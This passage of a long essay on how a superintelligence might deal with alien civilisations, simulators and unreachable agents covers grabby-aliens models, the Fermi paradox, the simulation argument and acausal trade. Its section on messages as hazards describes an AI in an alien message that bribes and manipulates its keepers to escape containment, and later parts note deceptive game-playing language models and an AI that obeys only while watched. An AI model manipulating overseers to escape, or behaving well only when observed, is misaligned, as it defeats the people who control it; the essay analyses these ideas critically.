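Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner came closer to Tennenholtz's setting in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025). Their language models wrote programs to play repeated games and could read their opponents' programs. Some programs cooperated, some maximised their own payoff, and some were deceptive. Language models can therefore play such games, but reading each other's code did not reliably lead them to cooperate. The code was also short and guaranteed to be the code that ran, which removes the hardest part of verification.

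In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 per cent of the games. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, and threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. This fits the fear that bargaining between capable agents can end in war. But the models had nothing real at stake, they may have been imitating the crises in novels and war games, and the simulation gave them no way to inspect each other or sign a binding treaty.

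None of these experiments tested safe Pareto improvements. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) outlines a plan to look for cases where current models endorse commitments that would rule out such improvements. He reports in his research agenda, from informal experience, that current models mostly reason poorly about the idea even when given plenty of background. Their failures may therefore be better evidence of unfamiliarity with the subject than of how a system that understood it would bargain.

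## Meeting other civilisations in space

A superintelligence that had absorbed every rival on its home planet could still meet an equal that began elsewhere. Astronomers have seen no sign of one, so estimates of the chance of a meeting come from models that rely on very few facts, mainly the date humans appeared and the apparent emptiness of the sky.

### The grabby aliens model

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilisations, which spread in every direction at a common speed, visibly change the regions they occupy, and stop only when they meet each other. No civilisation like ours can arise in a region they already hold. A civilisation is "quiet" if it stays small, dies out early or leaves no visible mark. A grabby civilisation could be an AI. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an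 expanding cosmological civilization*, points out that even if advanced species had no ambition to expand, a carelessly designed superintelligence built by one of them might expand.

The model's three parameters are how steeply the chance of such a civilisation arising increases with time, how often such civilisations arise overall, and how fast they expand.

The steepness comes from the *hard-steps model*, which the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. A step on the way to intelligent life is hard if it would usually take much longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance that a planet completes *n* hard steps within a time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ, so with six hard steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. On the rare planets that finish in time, the steps divide the habitable period into *n* + 1 parts of equal average length, even if some steps are much harder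 than others. Earth's habitable period lasts about 5.4 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain. Treating the remaining time as one of these parts gives an estimate of 3.9 hard steps, while using the 0.4 billion years before life appeared gives 12.5. Hanson and colleagues use six as their middle estimate and treat 3 to 12 as plausible.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates how often grabby civilisations arise by assuming that humanity has some chance of starting one within ten million years, and that today's date is typical of when they start. Such civilisations would then tend to begin around now, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. Today's date is evidence of when they start even if humanity never expands.

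The speed estimate is based on our not having seen any expanding civilisations. Suppose a civilisation began expanding at speed *v* at some time in the past. We could see it if its light had reached us, but we would not exist if its frontier had. Its frontier would not yet have reached us from a fraction 1 − (*v*/*c*)³ of the places from which its light could have, where *c* is the speed of light. This fraction is 88 per cent at half the speed of light, 27 per cent at 0.9*c* and 3 per cent at 0.99*c*. Fast expanders are therefore hard to see, because their frontier has already reached most of the places their light has. Hanson and colleagues calculate that grabby civilisations hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe today, so our failure to see any implies that they expand at more than about half the speed of light.

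Each civilisation ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the model's galaxy density, that is a region about 370 million to 2.5 billion light-years across. If our descendants expanded, they would meet another civilisation in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. With six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, 1% of grabby civilisations meet a neighbour within 19 million years of starting, a quarter within 490 million, and three quarters within 2.2 billion.

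### Are humans early?

Hanson and colleagues propose the model to explain why humans appeared so early. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them 2,000 times as long. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. If planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life, nearly all civilisations should therefore appear in the distant future. Even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years, six hard steps would put humans among about the earliest tenth of civilisations. Grabby aliens would explain why humans are so early, because if they will soon fill the universe, any civilisation that arises in an empty region has to arise before then.

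Another explanation is that planets around small stars are bad places for life, since they are exposed to violent flares and often keep one face permanently towards the star. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes life has to develop much as it did on Earth. For example, many planets seem to be covered by oceans, which would protect life from most of these problems.

The existence of hard steps is disputed. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) argues that the origin of humans, or something like them, was more predictable than Carter's model implies. It questions his assumption that life evolves independently of changes in its star, and argues that he neglected conditions that may have held evolution back. For instance, if animals could not evolve until oxygen had built up in the air, their late arrival would not show that they were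 improbable. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) considers this criticism strong enough to justify building a model without hard steps.

The criticism makes a meeting seem less likely by weakening the argument from earliness, but more likely by suggesting that more planets produce civilisations, any of which might expand. It also doesn't fully explain why humans appeared so early. Hanson and colleagues find that, even with a single hard step, humans would be in the earliest 1 per cent if planets stay habitable for trillions of years and small stars suit life as well as large ones.

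How much our earliness should strengthen belief in grabby aliens depends mostly on whether those small stars can support life. Suppose you start with a 20 per cent belief in grabby aliens, and think a civilisation would appear as early as ours half the time if they exist but only 1 per cent of the time if they don't. Your belief should rise to about 93 per cent. If you also think there is an even chance that small stars are barren, and that our date would then be unremarkable without aliens, it should rise only to about 33 per cent. Both calculations treat us as a random sample from all the civilisations that will ever exist, which is open to question.

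### Models without hard steps

Olson (2015), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, reached similar conclusions without the hard-steps law. His model specifies the expansion speed, the delay between a frontier's arrival and visible changes, and the rate at which expanding civilisations appear. He ties this rate to the formation of Earth-like planets and gives each planet 4.5 to 6 billion years to produce advanced life. If *f* is the rate per unit of volume and *V* the volume that one civilisation has filled by time *t* after starting at *t*′, the fraction of the universe still empty is

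*g*(*t*) = exp(−∫ *f*(*t*′) *V*(*t*′, *t*) d*t*′).

Olson then chooses the overall rate so that humanity arrives at the average time or somewhat late. Across 81 combinations of assumptions, the nearest visible galaxy-spanning civilisation is nearly always at least 250 million light-years away. If such civilisations expand at 0.9*c*, an observer like us should expect to see fewer than one of them. These results agree with those of Hanson and colleagues partly because both models use our arrival date to set the rate and assume that some civilisations expand between galaxies.

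Kipping's model leaves out even the history of planet formation. He calculates what fraction of galaxies must have launched a self-spreading wave of machines, or of anything else that prevents new observers from arising, for the waves to have filled half the universe by now. If launches could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, the fraction is one in a million for waves travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, and one in a billion at nearly the speed of light. The filled fraction of the universe is 1 − e^(−*kλ*), where *λ* is the launch rate and *k* a constant, so ten times as many launches would fill 99.9 per cent of it.

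Most possible launch rates therefore give a universe that is almost empty or almost full, and a superintelligence has neighbours still to meet only in a narrow range between. Whether we should expect to be in that range depends on how we reason from our own existence. Under one rule, we reason as if we were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist. Kipping argues that we can then learn little from being in an empty region, since observers like us can live nowhere else. Under another rule, we favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. If observers arise in proportion to *λ*, their number is proportional to *λ*e^(−*kλ*), which is greatest when 63 per cent of the universe is full. Neighbours are likely under this rule, but philosophers disagree about which rule is right.

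The assumption that expansion is visible is another weak point. An infrared survey of about 100,000 galaxies found none that was turning most of its starlight into waste heat. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that this counts against conspicuous civilisations but does not rule out machines that spread quietly. Hanson and colleagues accept that if the changes are subtle, we can no longer infer from the empty sky how fast aliens expand, and astronomers should look for faint circular borders. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) argues that the grabby picture is in tension with the principle that the universe is much the same everywhere, but accepts that searches of distant galaxies could test the idea.

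### The chance that nobody is there

In 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why we see no other civilisations when the galaxy has so many stars. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the puzzle comes from treating guesses as known values. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying factors such as the fraction of planets on which life begins. In a simplified example, the best guess for each of nine factors is 0.1, so one star in a billion has a civilisation and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations. The chance of an empty galaxy is then less than 1 in 10⁴³. But if each factor is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 0.2, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time, because several factors may be very small at once.

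Nobody knows how often life begins on a suitable planet, and Sandberg and colleagues represent this uncertainty with a distribution whose standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude. They set its midpoint at one origin of life per planet, an assumption that favours the existence of aliens. Under these assumptions, the mean number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy is 27 million, but the median is 0.32, and the chance that we are alone is 52 per cent in the galaxy and 38 per cent in the observable universe.

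We see no sign of other civilisations, which raises these figures by an amount that depends on what we infer from it. Finding nothing in radio searches of a thousand stars raises them only to 53 and 39 per cent. If civilisations that spread would have settled our part of the galaxy by now, the figures rise to 99.6 and 85 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the width of that one distribution. With a standard deviation of 10 orders of magnitude instead of 50, the same model gives a roughly 10 per cent chance, before accounting for any searches, that we are alone in the observable universe. Sandberg and colleagues defend the larger figure by comparing the origin of life to a random search among enormous numbers of molecular arrangements, but chemists may find a mechanism that makes the search much shorter. Sandberg and colleagues also treat the factors as mostly independent, and acknowledge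 that astronomers may have failed to recognise existing civilisations.

The model is also limited because it counts only the civilisations that exist at one time, and a superintelligence that lasts for billions of years could meet one that has not yet begun. On the paper's figures, the chance that anyone else is in the observable universe now is between 15 and 61 per cent, and a meeting also requires at least one side to expand. The grabby model's 200 million to 2 billion years is therefore an estimate of when a meeting would happen if expanding neighbours exist, and is little help in judging whether they do.

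### How much warning there would be

A frontier that sets out from distance *d* at speed *v* arrives *d*/*v* − *d*/*c* after the light from its departure. The table applies this formula to a distance of 100 million light-years. The last column also assumes that an occupied galaxy takes 10 million years to look different, as in Olson's 2015 model.

| Speed | Frontier's distance when its first light arrives | Warning | Warning if changes take 10 million years to show |
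|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5*c* | 50 million light-years | 100 million years | 90 million years |
| 0.9*c* | 10 million light-years | 11 million years | 1 million years |
| 0.99*c* | 1 million light-years | 1 million years | None; the frontier arrives 9 million years earlier |

The formula ignores the expansion of the universe, which hardly matters at 100 million light-years. Over billions of light-years, expansion lengthens the journey and prevents some frontiers from ever arriving.

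Eleven million years is ample time to build defences, but it is much less useful for claiming territory. Olson's 2017 paper describes a young civilisation that starts expanding as soon as it sees a rival begin to. If both expand at 0.9*c*, the rival has already crossed 90 per cent of the gap by then. They split the rest equally, so the young civilisation gets only 5 per cent of the distance between them. It can still expand in other directions until it meets another civilisation or the expansion of the universe puts further galaxies out of reach.

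Faster travel therefore helps the latecomer only up to a point, which Olson puts at about 0.75*c*. If both civilisations can travel faster than that, any further increase in speed leaves the latecomer with less territory. If the latecomer sees two rivals 3 billion light-years away and at right angles to each other in the sky, and all three expand faster than 0.76*c*, it eventually runs into one of them in every direction. These results assume that the civilisations expand at equal speeds, that they don't fight, and that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it.

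### What old light leaves out

A civilisation seen from 100 million light-years away appears as it was 100 million years ago. An observer might measure its size, its energy use and how fast its edge was moving, then work out where that edge would be now if nothing had changed. The light would not show whether the civilisation had since split into rival parts, changed its aims or stopped expanding. It would reveal even less about how the civilisation would respond to an offer or a threat.

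Asking the other civilisation questions would not help much. If a superintelligence sends a question the moment it sees a frontier set out at 0.9*c*, the question meets the frontier 5.3 million years later, and a prompt reply takes another 5.3 million years to return. The frontier arrives about 600,000 years after that reply. An answer from the other civilisation's home world could not arrive before the frontier does.

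### Would the two sides be equal?

Most meetings would probably be between technological equals, because both civilisations would have reached *technological maturity*, the state of having nearly every capability that physics allows. Suppose a civilisation takes a million years to get from its first radio telescopes to maturity, and another civilisation's frontier is equally likely to reach it at any time in the 500 million years after those first telescopes. The chance that the frontier arrives before the younger civilisation matures is 1 in 500. In that case the younger civilisation would be almost helpless, but in the other 499 cases neither side would have a weapon that the other could not build.

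Civilisations with equal technology can have unequal resources. In the grabby model, the largest may hold hundreds of times as many galaxies as the smallest. The difference may matter little at first, because only nearby galaxies can send help quickly. If both sides can draw on everything within 50 million light-years of the border, they start a war with similar forces, whatever the size of their territories. The larger side gains an advantage if the war lasts long enough for its distant reserves to arrive, or if it moved them forward beforehand.

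Two mature civilisations may also have prepared differently, with one using its galaxies for computation, for example, and the other using them for weapons. Each would see the other by light that left long ago, so it might not be able to tell which the other had chosen. If they were equally powerful, the bargaining problems described earlier would be harder to escape, since neither could impose its terms.

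### Messages as a hazard

A message travels faster than any frontier and takes far fewer resources to send than a fleet. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, argue that nobody can be certain a complex message is safe. People could print a simple picture and study it on paper, where only its meaning could do harm. But a long message would probably contain compressed data, large diagrams or algorithms, and reading it would mean running the sender's instructions on a computer. Even TeX, a system for typesetting equations, is a full programming language in which someone could write a virus.

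The physicist Richard Carrigan proposed reading messages from other civilisations on isolated computers. Hippke and Learned imagine a message containing an AI that is presented as a guide to a galactic library. The recipients run it on the Moon, next to bombs ready to destroy it. The AI offers a cure for cancer in return for 10 per cent more computing power, and the recipients accept. Later it offers designs for tiny machines that nobody understands, or tells a guard that it can save his dying daughter. Hippke and Learned conclude that if the AI has some chance of escaping in every period, it will escape eventually. If that chance is 1 per cent a year, for example, the probability that it escapes within a century is 63 per cent.

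That conclusion holds only if the keepers go on running the AI and the yearly chance does not shrink towards zero. The keepers could instead run it once, for an hour, and then destroy the machine. The lack of a guarantee is also a weak reason to destroy a message, since people run complex software every day without proof that it is harmless. Hippke and Learned themselves think the danger is very small and the possible benefit very large, and they strongly encourage people to read an incoming message.

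A superintelligence would have no frightened guard who could be bribed, and could probably analyse code much better than people can. It might still have blind spots, as the superhuman Go programs did. A sender millions of light-years away would have no copy of the superintelligence to practise against, but an AI inside the message could study its host once the AI was running. A cautious recipient would therefore limit what the AI could learn as well as what it could do. The recipient might run the message at a remote outpost and accept only short answers to questions fixed in advance, though it would then lose most of the library.

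Destroying the message works only if every recipient agrees to do it. Hippke and Learned note that the message cannot be contained if the signal repeats and amateurs can pick it up. A civilisation spread over many stars has a similar problem, because one curious colony could run the message even if all the others had refused to.

### Preparing before anyone is in sight

A superintelligence has little reason to rush its expansion for fear of losing territory. If two civilisations expand towards each other at 0.9*c* and one starts a million years late, the border moves 450,000 light-years in the other's favour, which is tiny when the gap between them is hundreds of millions of light-years wide. A superintelligence that paused for a thousand years to check its own aims would lose 450 light-years. Speed matters more than an early start, since a frontier that travels 1 per cent slower arrives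 about 11 million years later after a billion light-years.

Defence is harder to postpone, because the warning may be short or absent. Suppose a superintelligence thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of meeting a rival, and that keeping 1 per cent of its resources in reserve would cut its losses in a meeting from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. The reserve would save 4.5 per cent on average, so it is worth keeping. If the chance of a meeting were only 5 per cent, the reserve would save 0.75 per cent, which is less than the 1 per cent set aside. The disagreement over whether anyone is out there therefore affects how heavily a civilisation should arm. Most of the reserve could be unused matter, which a civilisation can turn into weapons later, or into something else if nobody comes.

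The expanding frontier also needs a policy for dealing with other civilisations before it meets any, because instructions sent from home later may not arrive in time. An order sent at light speed 10 million years into the journey reaches a frontier moving at 0.9*c* 100 million years after departure, and one moving at 0.99*c* only after a billion years.

A civilisation could adopt a policy of stopping wherever another has arrived first. Hanson and colleagues leave open whether civilisations that meet will fight or keep peaceful borders. But the line where two frontiers touch is an obvious place to stop, and both sides can identify it without communicating. This is only a convention, like driving on the left. A civilisation that had wasted no effort on distant galaxies might think the rule unfair, and one with large reserves might expect to do better by ignoring it.

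A superintelligence also has to decide how visible to be. If it hides its expansion, a hostile neighbour has less time to prepare and fewer targets it can find. But a neighbour that would have stayed out of an occupied region may think the region is empty and send its own probes there, and the two could then meet with no border that either recognises.

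## Simulators and civilisations beyond observation

A neighbour that hides its expansion still has to send ships, which a superintelligence might detect. But simulators and civilisations beyond contact might never give any sign of themselves, so a superintelligence would have to judge by argument alone whether they exist.

### The simulation argument

In 2003, Bostrom argued that a technologically mature civilisation could run vast numbers of *ancestor simulations*, which recreate people like its own ancestors in enough detail for them to be conscious. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (Bostrom, 2025) claims that at least one of three things must be true:

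- *Extinction*: humanity will very probably die out before it can run such simulations.
- *Abstention*: civilisations that could run many of them almost never do.
- *Simulation*: we are almost certainly living in one.

Suppose a fraction *f* of civilisations like ours reach maturity, a fraction *g* of those run ancestor simulations, and those that do run an average of *N* each. If a simulation contains about as many people as a real history, the fraction of people who are simulated is *fgN*/(*fgN* + 1). If one civilisation in a hundred matures, one in a hundred of those runs simulations, and each runs a million, then *fgN* is 100 and 99 per cent of people are simulated. Since *N* could be enormous, the simulated fraction is small only if *f* or *g* is close to zero.

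The last step goes from this fraction to the probability that you are simulated. The philosopher Brian Weatherson points out in *Are You a Sim?* (2003) that the argument depends on treating the two as equal. Bostrom defends this by arguing that simulated and unsimulated people cannot tell which they are. If 99 per cent of them are simulated and they all guess that they are not, 99 per cent will be wrong.

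Bostrom gives the idea that we are simulated a "substantial probability" but no number, because he sees no strong evidence for or against any of the three claims. He notes that many people find it obvious which claim is true, but that they disagree about which.

### Objections to the argument

Some critics reply that no computer could simulate a whole universe. Bostrom answers that a simulation only has to seem real to the people inside it. It could leave out atoms until someone used a microscope, and if anyone noticed a mistake, the simulators could edit that person's memory or restart from a saved point.

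A harder objection is that we know what computers can do only from the physics around us, which may be nothing like the simulators' physics. Bostrom replies that if we are simulated, one of his three claims is true anyway, and if we are not, our physics is real and the argument works. But if we assume we are not simulated, we can't use the guessing argument to show that we probably are. We might belong to the small unsimulated minority, in a universe where neither extinction nor abstention is the rule.

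Other objections concern *self-locating belief*, or belief about who or where you are in the world. Someone who sees a real tree may have evidence that a simulated person, who only seems to see one, lacks. If so, we cannot simply count the two together. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) denies that the number of copies of a mind fixes the probability of what it will experience next. On this theory, switching off a simulation would not generally end its inhabitants' experience from their own point of view. The paper calls this prediction counterintuitive and dependent on the theory.

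Another problem is that the fraction of people who are simulated is undefined if there are infinitely many simulated and unsimulated people. Bostrom suggests measuring the fraction within a sphere around the computer that runs our simulation, then letting the sphere grow without limit.

Even those who accept the counting disagree about the probability that we are simulated. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, puts it just below 50 per cent. He starts with even odds on whether anyone ever makes such simulations. If someone makes *N* of them, we are simulated with probability *N*/(*N* + 1), so the overall probability is half of that. The result mostly reflects his starting odds. He adds that if humanity began making such simulations, we would very probably be simulated.

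Thomas (2021), in *Simulation expectation*, also argues that we are much more likely to be simulated than not, but denies that running many simulations ourselves must raise the odds. The odds might not rise if, as Bostrom suggests may happen, simulators stop simulated civilisations from running their own simulations because these would use too much computing power. Suppose one real civilisation runs 1,000 simulations and lets only one of them run its own. The odds that we are simulated start above 1,000 to 1. If we then run many simulations, we must be either the real civilisation or the one exception, and the odds fall to even.

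### Why intelligence might not settle it

A superintelligence would have better evidence than we do about extinction and abstention. If it reached technological maturity without meeting great danger, extinction would become less likely. It could also consider whether minds like its own would want to run ancestor simulations. But this evidence would only shift probability among the three claims, and the superintelligence might still be unable to tell whether it was simulated.

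A superintelligence could look for physical signs that it is in a simulation. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) lists limits imposed by a grid, rounding errors in the laws of physics, and shortcuts that save computing power. For example, if space were a grid, the most energetic cosmic rays might arrive unevenly from different directions. Bostrom replies that physicists' own simulations already use methods that remove this effect, and that simulators would be more likely to invent plausible observations than to calculate a grid the size of the universe. Simulators could also alter the readings on any instrument.

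Finding nothing would therefore prove little. Simulators could reveal themselves at any time, for instance by making a window appear with a message explaining the situation, but the superintelligence could not force them to. A simulated mind's thoughts are data on its simulators' hardware, so the simulators could run a copy of the mind in advance to see what it would do, while the mind could not do the same to them. This is an extreme case of the one-way prediction that Wolpert's theorems allow.

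*A Relative Church-Turing-Deutsch Thesis from Special Relativity and Undecidability* (2022) offers a philosophical conjecture, without proof, that the problem of proving that our universe is a simulation is undecidable. If so, no general procedure could solve it.

A superintelligence might also decide not to test whether it lives in a simulation. The philosopher Preston Greene argued in 2020 that if simulators want to learn how real civilisations develop, a simulation loses its value once its inhabitants discover the truth, and the simulators may end it. Bostrom agrees that we should probably avoid a decisive experiment, but he thinks purely philosophical reasoning is safe because real civilisations would reason the same way and reach the same conclusions.

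A superintelligence's importance might make it more inclined to suspect that it is simulated. Bostrom suggests that world-famous people have an extra reason to think they are simulated, because simulators may be more interested in them than in ordinary people. By the same reasoning, the first superintelligence on a planet would have an even stronger reason, though Bostrom admits that the rules for this kind of inference are unclear.

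### The cosmic host

Simulators could be part of what Bostrom calls the *cosmic host*, the entity or entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale of existence. His draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) argues that such a host may have norms that a superintelligence would have reason to follow.

He first argues that a host probably exists, because it could exist in so many ways. We might be simulated, the universe might be infinite and so contain infinitely many advanced civilisations, or there might be other universes or a god. Humans might also create the first member by building a superintelligence. The disputed rule from the previous section that favours hypotheses with more observers would raise the probability further.

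The chance that we are simulated may depend on how we interpret quantum physics. Suppose a fair quantum coin decides whether a simulator arises who will run 1,000 copies of our history. If only one outcome happens, we might put the chance that we are simulated at about half. Under the *many-worlds* interpretation, both outcomes happen, in branches of equal weight, so the simulated histories together outweigh the two unsimulated ones by 500 to 1. The expected number of simulations is 500 in both cases.

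The next premise is that the host may care about regions it does not control, either because it cannot reach them or because it chooses to hold back. Bostrom compares this restraint to that of parents who hope their child will take over the family farm but would not inject the child with a drug that guaranteed it. The host might care about the inhabitants for their own sake. A member of the host might also care because another member is watching. If member B treats member A better when B predicts that humans will act a certain way, then A wants humans to act that way.

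Bostrom then argues that the host could influence such regions indirectly. It could do things in its own territory that outsiders care about, and make these depend on how it predicts they will behave. Outsiders who realised this would have a reason to behave as the host wished. The host might also gain direct control later, for example if an isolated civilisation built a superintelligence that joined it.

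From this he concludes that there may be *cosmic norms*, rules that most of the host's members follow or support. He allows for a wide range of hosts:

- a single being, or members so united that they act as one
- separate members who cooperate
- independent members whose aims have little to do with each other
- members in open conflict

Members might agree because advanced societies tend to develop the same values, or even because badly designed AIs tend to go wrong in the same way. Members with different values might instead coordinate, either through contact or by modelling each other's choices. Even members at war might support a common norm, as two countries at war may both wish someone strong enough would force them to stop.

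The first premise is the easiest to accept, but much of its support comes from possibilities that barely support the later ones. An infinite universe would contain infinitely many civilisations, yet none of their preferences need dominate. The other premises are only possibilities, and doubts about each one accumulate. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a host exists and, at each later step, a 50 per cent chance that it cares about our region, can influence it, has shared norms, and has norms that we could discover. The chance that all five hold is then under 6 per cent. A superintelligence might still take that chance seriously if enough were at stake.

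### Influence without contact

If no message can pass between two agents, neither can threaten, pay or inform the other in the usual way. Writers on decision theory have proposed three ways one might still affect what the other does.

#### Modelling each other's choices

In *acausal trade*, two agents exchange favours without communicating. Suppose a superintelligence wants mathematical proofs, and a civilisation it can never contact wants every extinct language in the universe reconstructed:

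1. The civilisation works out what kinds of superintelligence probably exist beyond its reach.
2. It models how one that wants proofs would choose.
3. If the modelled superintelligence reconstructs languages, the civilisation spends some of its own resources on proofs.
4. The real superintelligence works out that a civilisation like this may exist, and reconstructs the languages.

If it gives up 1 unit of value for the languages and values the distant proofs at 20, the trade is worthwhile when it thinks there is more than a 5 per cent chance that its choice will bring about the proofs. But each side has to guess what a stranger wants and how the stranger will respond to its guess, and neither can ever check that the other kept its side of the trade.

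Whether the trade makes sense also depends on decision theory. A causal decision theorist would refuse, because reconstructing languages here cannot affect anything beyond the reach of a signal. But if the civilisation's model of the superintelligence is detailed enough to be a mind, a superintelligence that knows this cannot rule out that it is the model. If it is, its choice causes the civilisation to carry out its side of the trade, so even a causal decision theorist may have a reason to cooperate.

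#### Correlated choice

*Correlated choice* does not require anyone to model anyone else in detail. You choose in the light of the fact that similar reasoners elsewhere probably choose alike, with no causal contact. Caspar Oesterheld applied this idea to the whole of existence in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017):

1. A large enough universe contains many agents who make decisions much as you do but want different things.
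2. Your choice is evidence of what they will choose.
3. If you help to achieve their goals where this is cheap, they are therefore more likely to help to achieve yours.
4. Everyone gains, because each agent can do some things for others more cheaply than they can do them for themselves.

Suppose you have 100 units to spend. A unit is worth 1 to you if you spend it on your own goal, and 3 to a distant agent if you spend it on that agent's goal. The distant agent faces the same choice. If both of you are selfish, each gets 100. If both spend half on the other's goal, each gets 50 + 150 = 200. Let *d* be the amount by which your helping raises the probability that the other helps. Helping means giving up 50 for an expected gain of 150*d*, so it is worthwhile when *d* is above one third.

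As with copies in the prisoner's dilemma, an evidential decision theorist would help in that case and a causal one would not.

The argument also depends on how similar the agents are. Civilisations that have never been in contact have no common maker, so they would be similar only if they had independently reached the same solution to a similar problem. Meulemans and colleagues also consider this possibility. Such civilisations may all have discovered arithmetic, but that is weak evidence that they make decisions alike. An agent would also have to estimate what its unseen partners want and how much weight to give each of them. This resembles choosing weights in a merger, except that the parties cannot negotiate.

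#### The universal prior

The *universal prior*, or Solomonoff prior, gives a starting weight to every program that might be producing a reasoner's observations. A program *n* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The reasoner then updates these weights like any Bayesian learner. No computer can calculate this prior exactly, but a superintelligence might approximate it.

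Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that agents inside some of these programs could bias the predictions:

1. Some short programs describe simple universes where intelligent life evolves and takes control of its surroundings.
2. The inhabitants realise that their universe, together with a simple rule for reading data out of it, is a short program with a large weight in the universal prior.
3. They arrange matter where such a rule would read it, so that the data match what an important reasoner in some other universe observes.
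4. The reasoner cannot discard this program, because it has predicted everything correctly so far.
5. Before a crucial decision, the inhabitants change the data so that the reasoner makes a false prediction and does what they want.

Such a roundabout program can still be shorter than the honest one. Suppose the honest program needs 300 bits to state our laws of physics and 200 more to pick out the reasoner's sensor from everything in our universe, for a total of 500. The roundabout program needs only 130 bits to specify the inhabitants' universe and the rule for reading it. The inhabitants must still select our laws from all the possibilities, which we can count as another 300 bits, but they then need to choose only among reasoners with important decisions to make. If there are about a million of these, that choice takes 20 bits. The total is 450 bits, and since each bit saved doubles a program's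 weight, the roundabout program outweighs the honest one by about a million billion to one.

These numbers are invented, and small changes reverse the result. If a 60-bit rule could pick out the sensor, the honest program would need only 360 bits and would dominate. The inhabitants would also need vast computing power to imitate another universe, and a reason to care what happens there. A reasoner could protect itself by giving less weight to long-running programs, or by distrusting any hypothesis that disagrees with the others only when the stakes are high. Christiano's argument is therefore more convincing as a warning against using the unmodified universal prior than as a prediction about what a superintelligence will believe.

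### Belief and existence

A superintelligence that falsely believed in simulators could spend its life trying to please them. Most of these agents could therefore change its behaviour without existing, but they would have to exist to do anything in return:

| Route | What would change its behaviour | What needs the agents to exist |
|---|---|---|
| Simulators who reward or punish | Belief that it may be simulated | Any reward, punishment or shutdown |
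| Acausal trade | Belief that others model its choice and respond | Any payment |
| Correlated choice | Belief that similar reasoners exist elsewhere | Any help from them |
| Universal prior | A prior that gives their programs enough weight | Any benefit to them, but not the bias |

The universal prior differs from the other cases because the superintelligence need not explicitly believe in the agents. A program's output is a mathematical fact, whether or not anything ever runs the program. The inhabitants of a purely hypothetical universe could therefore bias a reasoner that had never thought about them.

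If simulators exist, they can also affect a superintelligence that does not believe in them. They could end its world or rewrite its memory without it ever suspecting they exist.

### Whether opposed possibilities cancel out

For any simulator who would reward an action, we can imagine another who would punish it. If the two are equally likely and the stakes are equal, their incentives cancel out and the superintelligence can ignore both. Pascal's wager is the argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Critics have long made the same objection to it, that a different god might punish believers.

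The cancellation has to be very precise when the stakes are high. Suppose a superintelligence could build a monument for 0.5 units. It thinks some simulators would give it 1,000 units for doing so and others would take 1,000 away. Building is worthwhile if the generous simulators are more likely than the hostile ones by more than 0.05 percentage points. Nobody can estimate such probabilities that precisely, so the decision would depend on guesswork. A superintelligence could avoid this by counting a difference as zero when it is too small to justify, or by giving less weight to enormous rewards, but it would need a reason to adopt such a rule.

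Some opposed possibilities are clearly not equally likely. Simulators who are studying history, for example, probably want the inhabitants to behave naturally. In 2001 the economist Robin Hanson used this kind of reasoning to advise people on how to live in a simulation. Bostrom accepts that Hanson's points may be sound, but considers them weak and partly outweighed by others. He recommends that people live much as they would if they were not simulated, though he thinks such considerations may matter more to a superintelligence.

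Correlated choice doesn't require guessing about rewards, but the partners' wishes may conflict. If half of them want galaxies filled with life and half want galaxies left empty, no policy towards galaxies helps them all. In the universal prior, the inhabitants of different simple universes might push a prediction in opposite directions. Their influences would not necessarily cancel out, because a program ten bits shorter than the shortest competing program has about a thousand times its weight.

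### Norms that nobody can state

A superintelligence convinced that a host exists would still have to work out what the host wants. Bostrom says that cosmic norms might allocate votes by person, civilisation, energy or computing power, and that we should not insist on whichever scheme seems fairest to us. He suggests that a newcomer should be cooperative, modest and respectful, which is reasonable advice but settles few decisions.

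His discussion shows how little can be inferred about what kind of AI the host would welcome. He thinks that members may care most about whether a new AI is cooperative, which depends partly on how easily its goals can be satisfied. People would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred, so an AI that shared human values might be content with a modest share. If failed attempts to give AIs human values usually produce AIs with various goals that compete for resources, the host might want humans to succeed. But if failed attempts nearly always produce the same goal, and most of the host consists of AIs with that goal, the host might want humans to fail.

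Agents that share a goal can also want different outcomes. If every member of the host wants high reward for itself, another AI that wants high reward for itself does not help them. They would prefer an AI that wants *them* to have high reward.

Bostrom also considers moral reasons to follow the norms. Morality might partly consist of them, we might owe the host the courtesy a visitor owes a household, or the host might know more about morality than we do. But only the first reason connects the norms directly to what is right, and it relies on a disputed theory of morality. A superintelligence that obeyed only out of self-interest might stop if it became sure that nobody was watching.

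### Experiments with language models

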